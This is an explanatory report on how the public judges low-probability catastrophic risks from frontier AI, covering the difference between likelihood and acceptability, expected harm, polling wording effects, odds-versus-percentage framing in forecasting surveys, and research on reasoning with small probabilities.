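# Informed public judgement on low-probability catastrophic AI risks

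## What does it mean to ask the public about an unlikely catastrophe?

Informed public judgement is what members of the public think about an issue after receiving balanced information, having time to consider it and, usually, discussing it with others. Some researchers want to know the public's informed judgement of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems of their day, because many specialists see a small but real chance that such systems will kill a large share of humanity. That danger would extend to nearly everyone alive, very few of whom have had a say in it.

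A government deciding whether a company may train a model stronger than any now in use might receive very different estimates from its advisers of the chance of a catastrophe, meaning an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. In Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert's estimate ranged from 0.08% by 2030, if AI progresses slowly, to 10% by 2100, if it progresses rapidly. The 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of "catastrophic outcomes" within five years at 10% or more for 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, though such outcomes need not kill a tenth of humanity. Even if the minister in charge settles on 1%, someone must still judge whether that chance is acceptable, because a forecast only estimates how likely a catastrophe is.

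### Likelihood and acceptability

How likely the catastrophe is if the company goes ahead is a question of fact. Perhaps nobody knows the answer, but some estimates are better than others, and evidence can improve them. How much of that risk is worth taking, for what benefit, and who should decide are questions of value, and people can disagree about them even when they agree on every fact.

Surveys often blur how likely people think a catastrophe is with whether they would accept the risk. One person might put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and accept it, hoping that the same models will cure the disease that is killing a relative. Another might put it at 0.1% and refuse, because no company has the right to put other people's children at risk. If a survey asks whether they worry about AI catastrophe, both may well tick the same box. "Worried" can mean that a person thinks the event is probable,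 thinks it would be dreadful, or objects to the way others are imposing the risk, and the number of people who tick the box does not show which they meant.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how older industries separate the likelihood of a harm from its acceptability. Analysts estimate how severe and how probable the harm is, and in a separate step someone compares the result with a limit set beforehand. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate how often a control system fails, but the limit reflects how many crashes a society will accept in exchange for air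 travel. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration sets that limit, not the companies. Such a limit is called a risk tolerance, which is the highest level of a given risk that a person, company or society will accept for stated benefits. AI companies have mostly not stated one, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer at 4% on stating its risk tolerance.

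Expertise matters differently for the two questions. People who know how models behave under test, how pathogens spread or how often safeguards fail are better placed to say how likely a disaster is. But they have less authority on this than an aircraft engineer has on crashes, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to count. Ziosi and colleagues note that where such data are missing, analysts may have to rely on expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists. They add that its limits for frontier AI remain underexplored.

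Experts can inform a judgement about whether a risk is acceptable by explaining what would be lost by delaying, which benefits are realistic and which safeguards exist. But knowing how to train a neural network does not make someone's appetite for risk more correct than a bus driver's, and the bus driver stands to lose just as much. Xiyue (2026) similarly argues in the blog post *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that ordinary citizens are well suited to deliberate about what a society values and how much risk it will bear for it. Xiyue would leave the diagnosis of technical incidents to specialists, because it requires speed, narrow knowledge and sometimes secrecy. Emergencies need both groups, and Xiyue suggests that citizens agree in advance on the limits within which officials may act quickly.

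The division is not perfectly clean. Somebody has to choose what counts as a catastrophe, and drawing the line at a tenth of humanity is a judgement about which losses matter most. The likelihood also depends on what people decide to do. Forecasting Research asked respondents to estimate the risk separately for slow and rapid AI progress, and governments can influence which one happens. So the useful factual question is always how likely the catastrophe is if we allow a given activity under given safeguards, compared with the alternative.

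### Probability, odds and expected harm

A probability is a number between 0 and 1, or 0% and 100%, that expresses how likely an event is. The probability that an ageing pump will fail can be based on a count of past failures. For an AI catastrophe, the probability expresses a degree of belief, which arguments and indirect evidence may support well or badly. Odds express the same information as the ratio of the chance that the event happens to the chance that it does not, so a probability of *p* gives odds of *p* / (1 − *p*). A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, 1% is 1 to 99, and the experts' lowest estimate, 0.08%, is 1 to 1,249.

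Either number means little without a time period, because small risks add up. If a government approves twenty models, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or about 9.5%. An official who found 0.5% tolerable each time might never have agreed to 9.5%. AI developers often assess a new model by the risk it adds to some baseline, such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues raise the related worry that the total risk can then grow through steps that each look small.

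Expected harm combines probability with severity: multiply each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. Consider a type of machine that kills one person per accident and has 80,000 accidents a year across the world. Its expected toll is 80,000 deaths a year. Now consider a technology that in any given year has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 800 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity, and otherwise kills nobody:

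0.0001 × 800,000,000 = 80,000 expected deaths a year.

By this measure the two are equally bad. But the machines kill about 8 million people over a century, in plain view, while the technology has about a 99% chance of killing no one and about a 1% chance of killing 800 million. The technology poses a tail risk, an unlikely outcome that would do very great harm. The name refers to the thin end of a graph that plots possible losses against their probability. Even a 0.08% chance of killing 800 million people amounts to 640,000 expected deaths, which is why such a small probability can trouble people.

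### Why equal expected deaths may not settle the matter

Someone who cares only about the expected number of deaths has no reason to prefer either the machines or the technology. There is a serious case for that position. A death is equally bad for the person who dies whether or not 800 million others die too, and a government that pays more to prevent a death in a catastrophe than a death in an accident will, on average, let more people die. Still, many people would treat the two differently, and they have reasons that do not depend on a mistake about the numbers.

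One difference is irreversibility. After an accident, investigators can find the faulty part and regulators can order a repair, so a yearly toll of 80,000 may fall over time. Society could learn from a catastrophe only after 800 million people had died, and the catastrophe may destroy the institutions needed to learn from it. If nobody survives, every later generation is also lost, which a count of deaths leaves out.

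Compensation also fails at this scale. When a machine kills a worker, the family can sue or claim on insurance, because the living vastly outnumber the dead and can afford to pay. Ordinary risk is tolerable in large part because those who profit from a dangerous activity can make some amends to those it harms. Courts and insurers might not function if a tenth of humanity died, and if everyone died, nobody would be left to claim or pay. The argument therefore applies fully to extinction but only partly to a catastrophe as defined above, which most people would survive.

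Another reason to ask the public is that people would be exposed to the risk without their consent. A farmer who has never used a chatbot would face the same danger as an AI company's shareholders, and could not avoid it by moving, changing jobs or declining to use the product. This is perhaps the weakest of the reasons on its own, since pedestrians do not consent to traffic either. It is stronger here because the catastrophe would be so large, and because many of the people at risk would receive little of the reward.

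The equality in the calculation also depends on the 1 in 10,000 figure, which is someone's estimate, whereas the 80,000 accidents are a count. If the estimate is ten times too low, the expected toll is 800,000 a year. The estimate could equally be ten times too high, but a cautious person may give more thought to the error that could kill hundreds of millions of people than to the one that would delay a useful product.

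These reasons do not establish how much extra weight a government should give a catastrophe. A person could accept all of them and still approve the model if the benefits looked large enough.

### Four ways of asking

An opinion survey asks the same questions of a sample that resembles the population. Respondents answer alone, in minutes, from whatever they already know or feel, so the survey measures opinion as it stands.

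Forecasting panels are designed for questions about how likely an event is. Their members give probabilities for precisely worded events, often repeatedly over months or years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the source of the 0.08% and 10% figures above, surveys experts, members of the public and superforecasters every month. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts of short-run events in past tournaments.

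In a deliberative poll, researchers survey a random sample, brief its members, have them talk in small groups and then survey them again. Ideally, a control group answers the same questions without the briefing or discussion, to show how far opinion would have moved anyway. The researchers measure how individual answers change, so the participants don't need to agree.

A mini-public is a small group of citizens whom organisers choose by lot (sortition) to resemble the population, usually balancing the group by age, sex, region and education. A citizens' assembly is a mini-public that meets over several days or weekends. Its members hear evidence, argue and write joint recommendations. Xiyue gives the example of the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which turned a long-term emissions target into concrete policy proposals.

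What makes a judgement "informed" is what people have received before they give it. The four instruments typically supply the following.

| Instrument | Information | Time | Discussion | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | Little beyond the question itself | Minutes | None | Perhaps a small payment for finishing |
| Forecasting panel | What members know or look up; sometimes other members' reasons | Hours, often over many rounds | Varies, often in writing | Reputation or prizes for accuracy |
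| Deliberative poll | Balanced briefing and questions to experts | A day or a weekend | Moderated small groups | Payment for attending |
| Citizens' assembly | Briefings and witnesses, some of whom members may request | Several days or weekends | Extended, towards joint recommendations | Payment for attending, and the prospect of an official response |

Being "informed" is a matter of degree, and a person may be informed about how likely a catastrophe is but not about what risk is acceptable. A superforecaster can spend weeks estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe without considering what probability would be fair to impose on strangers. Prizes for accuracy work only when the outcome will be known soon enough to score the forecast, which is not the case for a forecast about 2100. Value judgements have no outcome to score against, so organisers can only give people a reason to take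 the task seriously. Whoever writes the briefing also has some power over the conclusion, which is why the definition of informed public judgement requires the information to be balanced.

### Who decides now

As of December 2026, US companies mainly decide for themselves which frontier models to train and release. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, objects that a few firms and a couple of governments are choosing for everyone else. The federal government's formal role depends on developers' voluntary cooperation. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order from June, lets developers give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, but does not authorise compulsory licensing. The order covers models that meet a threshold for their ability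 to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks, and the director of the National Security Agency applies that threshold through a classified process.

In practice the government has more control than the word "voluntary" suggests. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the resulting system de facto licensing. Officials completed the testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News). In September, six companies signed a safety accord with the White House, which *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) treats as a continuation of self-regulation. They have since promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but these pledges are also voluntary. Three bills before Congress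 would let a federal regulator block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), but none has passed.

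## What do people say before a briefing, and how far does the wording decide it?

Most of the evidence on public opinion about AI and human extinction comes from surveys that people complete in minutes, without a briefing. Pollsters usually ask about extinction, a narrower event than a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. The share of people who express some belief in the danger or some concern about it ranges from 9% to 73% across different questions, countries and years. A politician could cite a figure from that range to support almost any position, so it matters how much of the spread reflects what people think and how much comes from how the questions are worded.

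### The gap between belief and priority

The US magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. According to its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents said extinction was likely but did not put AI among their top two issues.

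That leaves about 2% of voters who both expected extinction and ranked AI near the top. They were roughly 7% of those who expected extinction, while about 5% of other voters ranked AI that high. The 7% and 5% figures are approximate because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters treated AI as a leading issue.

Not caring is only one explanation. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives. Some may think no government could prevent the outcome. Others may have answered "likely" without believing it firmly enough to act on it. Respondents could also name only two issues, so someone who cannot pay the rent may fear AI and still choose prices and housing.

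British polls from August and September 2023 showed a similar gap. In *AI Safety Paper*, a report for the polling firm Public First, Dupont (2023) asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In response, 48% agreed and 12% disagreed. But when people had to choose three issues on which politicians should do more, only 4% chose regulating new technologies such as AI, and 50% chose hospital waiting lists. Dupont thinks the list sets too high a bar, and the rest of the polling supports the view that people can want the government to act on an issue without putting it in their top three. After reading about AI's possible benefits and risks, 53% favoured strict regulation even if it slowed the benefits down.

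### What newer polls found

In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 US adults, on behalf of Yahoo News, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% answered "somewhat" or "very" likely, about twice the share The Argument found seven months later. It seems unlikely that opinion changed that much in so short a time. Part of the difference may be due to the samples, since YouGov polled all adults and The Argument polled registered voters. The wording may also explain part of it, because people can answer "somewhat likely" without much conviction.

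Other answers in the Yahoo survey suggest that people used "likely" loosely. In the survey, 63% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. Yet Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If everyone answered both questions, at least 24% of the sample called both outcomes likely. The two are not strictly contradictory, because humans could lose control of an AI less intelligent than they are. Still, many respondents probably answered "somewhat likely" to anything that sounded plausible.

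Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports a text-message poll of 3,543 Australian adults, conducted from 2 to 4 October 2025. Asked a yes/no question about whether AI "presents a risk of human extinction in the next two decades", 25% said yes and 75% said no. Taken literally, anyone who puts the chance at even 1% should say yes. The large "no" vote suggests that people took the question to mean something like "Is this a serious danger in your lifetime?"

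In the United States, the latest polls followed a burst of news about AI risk. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Days later, according to SmarterArticles, a senior safety researcher put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years at more than one in ten. Politico then polled 2,064 US adults, and the Pakistani outlet Express News (2026) reported that 63% feared AI could wipe out humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) explains that this figure counts everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk. By the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. Many of these people had just heard that insiders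 were frightened, and none had received a balanced briefing.

Politico and Quinnipiac asked different questions, so their results cannot show how far the news moved opinion. YouGov's results give slightly better evidence of change over a longer period. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Wording could hardly explain why concern rose by 19 points among liberals but barely changed among conservatives.

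### How the format changes the share

In an open question, people have to think of AI for themselves. For *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults between 31 July and 2 August 2024 to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimated that 9% of Britons would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and 37% for pandemics.

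YouGov had asked Britons a similar question in 2023, but let them pick up to three threats from a list. About 17% picked AI, more than named it in the open question. Fewer chose climate change, 38% against 58% in the open question. Elsey and Moss think this is partly because people given the list seem to have ticked about two items each, while nearly everyone answering the open question filled in all three blanks. The higher figure for AI is more striking because people made fewer choices. Perhaps AI does not occur to people until they see it on a list, and then seems plausible. Or perhaps they do think of it, but worry that writing it down would look silly.

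Neither format measures how probable people think extinction is. Someone who considers it almost impossible can still name three causes, and someone who fears AI may leave it out because three other threats seem worse. The 9% is the share of people for whom AI comes to mind among the leading causes, so it cannot be compared directly with the share who call extinction "likely".

Dupont's polling contains a closer comparison, though on a different subject. When Public First asked people to tick the technologies they thought likely to arrive within 30 years, 43% ticked a computer program as intelligent as a human. When it asked about that technology directly in a separate poll in the same country, 72% said it was likely. People can skip an item on a list without effort, but they have to decide how to answer a direct question, and many people who have never considered a matter will lean towards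 agreement.

Naming a cause of extinction can also raise concern. In November 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 US adults how concerned they were "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race", and 43% chose one of the two strongest answers. In an earlier poll that year, YouGov found that fewer Americans were concerned about human extinction in general than about extinction from several particular causes, including AI. YouGov linked this to the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. But people can worry more about a threat they can picture without thinking it more probable, and that is not obviously irrational.

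The following table lists the results by size. The Yahoo row is YouGov's October 2025 survey, and Elsey and Moss are the source for YouGov's British list.

| What people had to do | Sample and date | Source | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down three likely causes of extinction | 1,452 British adults, July–August 2024 | Elsey and Moss | 9% named AI |
| Pick up to three causes from a list | British adults, 2023 | Elsey and Moss | 17% picked AI |
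| Say yes or no to a risk of extinction within 20 years | 3,543 Australian adults, October 2025 | Roy Morgan | 25% yes |
| Say whether extinction from AI is likely | 3,008 US voters, May–June 2026 | The Argument | 27% likely |
| Say how concerned they are | 1,989 US adults, November 2023 | YouGov | 43% concerned |
| Agree or disagree that the risk should be a global priority | UK adults, August–September 2023 | Dupont | 48% agree |
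| Say how likely AI is to destroy humanity | 1,770 US adults, October 2025 | SmarterArticles | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Say how large the risk is | 2,064 US adults, September 2026 | The Express Tribune | 63% at least moderate |
| Say how concerned they are about a threat to human survival | US adults, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 73% concerned |

The table can't isolate the effect of wording, because the countries and dates differ too, and the highest figures come from Americans who had just lived through a month of alarming news. Some rows measure likelihood, others concern or support for action. The usual margin of error doesn't account for any of these differences. For The Argument's 27%, it is less than two points either way, which covers only chance variation in who answers and not the effect of asking a different question.

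### Percentages against odds

The polls so far counted how many people gave each answer. When researchers ask each person for a number instead, the way the question is asked can have a far larger effect. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) describes the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held from June to October 2022. Experts and superforecasters estimated and debated the chances of various disasters. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates to get ordinary people's estimates for comparison.

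Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's leaders, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that the team found these people through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to answer surveys. The participants first gave their estimates as percentages. The median was 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts, and Karger's first thought was that the team might as well have asked random people on the internet.

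The team then asked the same people a different version of the question. It showed them ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning over a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X". This time the median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

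With a world population of 8.2 billion, the change has the following effect on expected deaths.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Expected deaths | Median as 1 in X | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 410 million | 1 in 15 million | about 550 | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 164 million | 1 in 30 million | about 270 | 600,000 |

Both estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. A 5% chance means 410 million expected deaths, and a chance exactly a million times smaller means 410. Spread over the rest of the century, 410 million is more than 5 million deaths a year, many times the 80,000 killed by the machines in the previous section's example. The actual lower estimate comes to about seven a year. The same people gave both estimates, though the higher one would justify almost any precaution and the lower one hardly any.

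The calculation depends on using the median, the middle answer when all the answers are ranked by size. If nine people in ten answer 1 in 15 million and the tenth answers 20%, the median is 1 in 15 million but the mean is about 2%. Anyone who turns a survey into expected deaths has to choose an average, and when opinions differ this much, the choice can matter as much as the format.

### Why the experiment does not isolate the format

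People gave far lower estimates in the second version, which used odds but also showed them a set of numbers, some of them tiny. Anchoring, in which a number or scale people have just seen pulls their estimates towards it, could have produced much of the drop by itself. The drop is therefore not clear evidence of a framing effect, in which answers change because a question with the same content is worded differently.

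To test this, Karger's team removed the rarest events from the list and asked again, and several respondents chose the lowest probability that remained. If they had been making their own estimate, a shorter list should not have changed it. Karger thinks they may be very bad at judging small probabilities, or may just be reporting that they think the risk is very low. In the second case, answering "1 in 10 million" is closer to choosing the lowest option on a scale than to giving a numerical estimate.

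The percentage version also anchors answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may settle on 1% or 2% because smaller answers need a decimal point. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of extinction at about 15%. She apparently considered 15% low. A respondent who means "very unlikely" might therefore write 2% in one survey and 1 in 30 million in the next without changing their mind.

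The versions differed in other ways too. The examples gave real information, so a person who learned how rarely lightning kills had some reason to revise a guess. Everyone had also answered in percentages first, and being asked again can suggest that the researchers expected a different answer. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that with the "1 in X" form, readers may take the larger denominator for the larger risk, and so judge 1 in 700 to be more likely than 1 in 500. A respondent who makes that mistake would raise X to express more fear.

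To separate these causes, researchers would need to change one thing at a time. They could randomly assign new respondents to six groups and have each person answer only once. Three groups would give percentages and three would give odds. Within each set of three, one group would see no examples, one would see common events such as a die landing on five, and one would see rare events such as death by lightning. The examples would use the same units as the answers, so the percentage group shown rare events would read that lightning kills 0.0003% of people.

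A difference in medians between the two groups without examples would show that the format matters by itself. The examples would matter if answers within the same format fell as the examples became rarer. The design would also show whether format and examples reinforce each other, for instance if rare examples lowered answers given as odds much more than answers given as percentages. It could not show which answer is closest to the truth, because nobody knows the true chance of extinction. Researchers can test whether examples make people more accurate only by using events with known frequencies.

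It would be worth adding one more question about whether a company should be allowed to train a more powerful model. Karger points out that nobody yet knows whether people's views on what to do change along with their estimates. If the estimates changed by a factor of a million and the policy answers stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the estimates had never guided people's judgement.

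### Experts are not immune

When Karger gave the interview, the institute had not tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters. Their answers may well vary less with the wording, since many of them had thought about these risks for years and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. But even if experts' estimates shifted by a factor a thousand times smaller than the public's, they would still change by a factor of several hundred. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters have limits when events are rare or unprecedented.

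Surveys of AI researchers have found a different kind of framing effect. In 2016 the research project AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some were asked when the chance of this would reach 50%, and their median answer was 40 years away. Others were asked for the chance of it happening within 40 years, and their median answer was 30%. Both questions concern the same forecast, so two similar groups should have put the chance within 40 years at about 50%.

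Another gap in the project's surveys is less clearly a framing effect. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, notes that the median date moved by 69 years when the question asked about automating all occupations instead of all tasks. One of the panel report's authors replied that people can reasonably dispute whether the two mean the same thing. If automating an occupation takes more than automating its tasks, some of the 69-year gap reflects a difference in what was asked, and only the rest is a framing effect.

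Bouchard mainly criticised a question in the panel's first report. Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots in some homes could unload a dishwasher. Respondents had no slower option. Bouchard objected that the descriptions could anchor respondents, because a person who sees those advances labelled "slow" may take them as a minimum.

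The report's author answered that respondents had to choose the scenario "best matching" events, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and added that some people thought the slow scenario had already come true. That answers the complaint about a missing option but doesn't rule out anchoring, because respondents can understand a scale perfectly and still be influenced by it. Only a second version with different scenarios could measure that influence. The author agreed that framing always has some effect and said the panel was testing for it.

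Another of Bouchard's objections led to a correction. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (titotal, 2025) works it out in detail. The report had stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the experts were forecasting what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, which is a vote share. A candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% chance of winning, and that chance can't be calculated from the expected vote share alone.

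An example adapted from the blogger's post, with its figures applied to shares of the panel, shows how far apart belief and answer can be. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. The expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The expert's best forecast of the vote share is then:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

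The same assumptions can be used to work back from an answer to the belief behind it. If an expert answered 23%, their belief *p* would have to satisfy 0.90*p* + 0.20(1 − *p*) = 0.23, which makes *p* about 4%. So the published 23% could come from an expert who considers rapid progress quite unlikely, or from one who misread the question and simply gave a probability. At least one superforecaster on the panel later admitted to misreading it this way, and titotal suspects that many others did too, since the question was three and a half pages long.

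By early December 2025 the institute had rewritten the finding to say that the average expert predicts 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger and a colleague defended the design, arguing that researchers can score a forecast of a vote in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They added that the report's main findings rest on several kinds of evidence. Titotal accepted both points and noted that the dispute concerned one question out of 18, but still recommended also asking for the direct probability. That seems right, since a survey can use the vote share to reward accuracy and the direct question to record belief. The panel's forecasts of catastrophe come from other questions.

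### What a raw percentage can support

A poll percentage is most informative when compared with another answer to the same question. Roy Morgan's "yes" share rose from 20% in 2023 to 25% in 2025, and chance variation in the 2025 sample is only about 1.4 points either way. More Australians now think that AI "presents a risk", however they understand the phrase. Groups within one poll can also be compared, because they all read the same words. In the 2025 survey, 32% of Australians aged 25 to 34 said yes, against 21% of those aged 65 and over.

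Rankings also seem to change less than percentages when the question format changes. Climate change and nuclear war were the top two threats in both British surveys, though in opposite order, followed by pandemics and then threats from space. AI ranked lower both times. A government could reasonably conclude that Britons in 2023 and 2024 saw AI as a real but lesser threat to humanity's survival, but not that 9% or 17% of them believed in the danger.

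These percentages measure how many people hold a view, not how large the risk is. The 27% of voters who call extinction likely have not given it a 27% probability, so multiplying that figure by the world's population would be meaningless. Even when people do give probabilities, Karger suggests testing a decision with each of the competing numbers to see whether it changes. Some decisions would be the same at 0.3% and 3%, the rough estimates of superforecasters and experts for AI, but hardly any could be the same at 2% and 1 in 30 million.

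These figures also don't measure what people want done. In September 2026, 63% of Americans told Politico's pollsters that they saw at least a moderate risk to humanity. That same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans wanted AI development to slow down but not stop.

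## Can people learn to reason with very small probabilities?

The people who put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% and then at 1 in 30 million may have lacked a teachable skill. This skill, probability literacy, is the ability to read, compare and use probabilities, including very small ones. Psychologists have studied it mostly through gambles, insurance and medical risks. They have found ways to help people reason about risks of about 1% or more, but much less that helps with risks of one in a million.

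### Why small probabilities are hard

Many people either round a small probability down to zero or treat it simply as "possible". In insurance experiments that Sunstein describes in *Probability Neglect* (2002), people offered little or nothing to insure against losses below a certain probability, and far more than the expected loss above it. In another study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car crash was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. That is not foolish for a single trip, but the chance of dying reaches 1% over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving. Sunstein thinks individuals can sensibly ignore such risks but governments can't, because if 200 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, about 400 of them will die.

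Some philosophers defend rounding tiny probabilities to zero even in careful analysis, because otherwise a very small chance of an enormous outcome can determine every decision. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* acknowledges the objections that rounding down ignores important outcomes and that any cut-off looks arbitrary.

Fractions cause a separate problem, because people attend to the number on top. Denes-Raj and colleagues found that people judge an event more likely when its chance is given as "10 in 200" than as "1 in 20", though both are 5%. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* reports a test in which 5 of 100 patients who took a drug died, compared with 80 of 800 who did not take it. The drug halved the risk, from 10% to 5%, but someone who compares 5 deaths with 80 will think it reduced the risk by much more. In the test, 71%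 of people with low numeracy (little skill with numbers) overestimated the benefit, compared with 25% of those with high numeracy.

Strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Sunstein calls this probability neglect. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people what they would pay to get out of an imaginary experiment. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1% chance of a $20 penalty and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the median payments were $7 at 1% and $10 at 99%.

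The evidence is less solid than those figures suggest. According to FORRT's replication database entry *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, a large project failed to reproduce a different result from the same paper, about attractive outcomes, and found a slight effect in the opposite direction. The project did not retest the result about shocks. Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. The averages were $71 for a risk of 1 in a million and $194 for one ten times larger. When he described the cancer in gruesome detail, they were $133 and $241. The gruesome wording weakened the effect of probability, as Sunstein had predicted, but not by a statistically significant amount. With both descriptions combined, a tenfold increase in risk only about doubled the payment.

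The psychologist Paul Slovic attributes part of this to the affect heuristic, in which people rely on a general good or bad feeling about a technology instead of weighing its risks and benefits separately. In a 2000 experiment, Slovic and colleagues found that people who read that a technology had large benefits judged it less risky, though they had learned nothing about its risks. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment and again found that people's judgements of risk and benefit moved in opposite directions. Reading about the diseases AI might cure could therefore lower people's estimates of its danger without giving them any evidence about that danger.

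Slovic also argues that the public has sound concerns, such as who controls a risk and who bears it, that experts miss when they count only deaths. Sunstein doubts that this explains most of the disagreement. An experiment by Peter Sandman and colleagues, which Sunstein reports, partly supports both views. People saw nuclear waste as a much greater threat than radon, a natural gas, when the two posed the same risk. The difference was almost as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater. Someone can reasonably object more to a danger that a company created. But people also responded in the same way to nuclear-waste risks of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million, which is harder to explain as a concern about fairness.

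Finally, people respond differently to risks they read about and risks they learn from experience. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, had people choose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points. Of those who read these odds, 64% took the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned the odds by pressing buttons that produced one outcome per press. People typically pressed about 15 times in total before choosing. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance (0.9<sup>7</sup>) of never seeing the large loss.

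Experience becomes more misleading as events get rarer. Someone who lives for 80 years beside a hazard that strikes once in 1,000 years has a 92% chance of never seeing it. Ten years without an AI catastrophe would be about 90% likely even if the risk were 1% a year. People who use a chatbot every day without incident may therefore dismiss the danger, while people who have only read the forecasts may exaggerate it.

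### How much weight a small chance gets

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to describe how people actually choose between gambles, replaces each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*). In their 1992 version the weight is:

*w*(*p*) = *p*<sup>g</sup> / (*p*<sup>g</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>g</sup>)<sup>1/g</sup>

If *g* is 1, the weight equals the probability. When *g* is below 1, people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Tversky and Kahneman estimated *g* at 0.61 for gains, which gives the following weights.

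| Probability | Weight | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42% | 0.8 |
| 10% | 19% | 1.9 |
| 1% | 5.5% | 5.5 |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 14 |
| 1 in a million | 0.022% | about 220 |

For losses they estimated *g* at 0.69, so that a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%.

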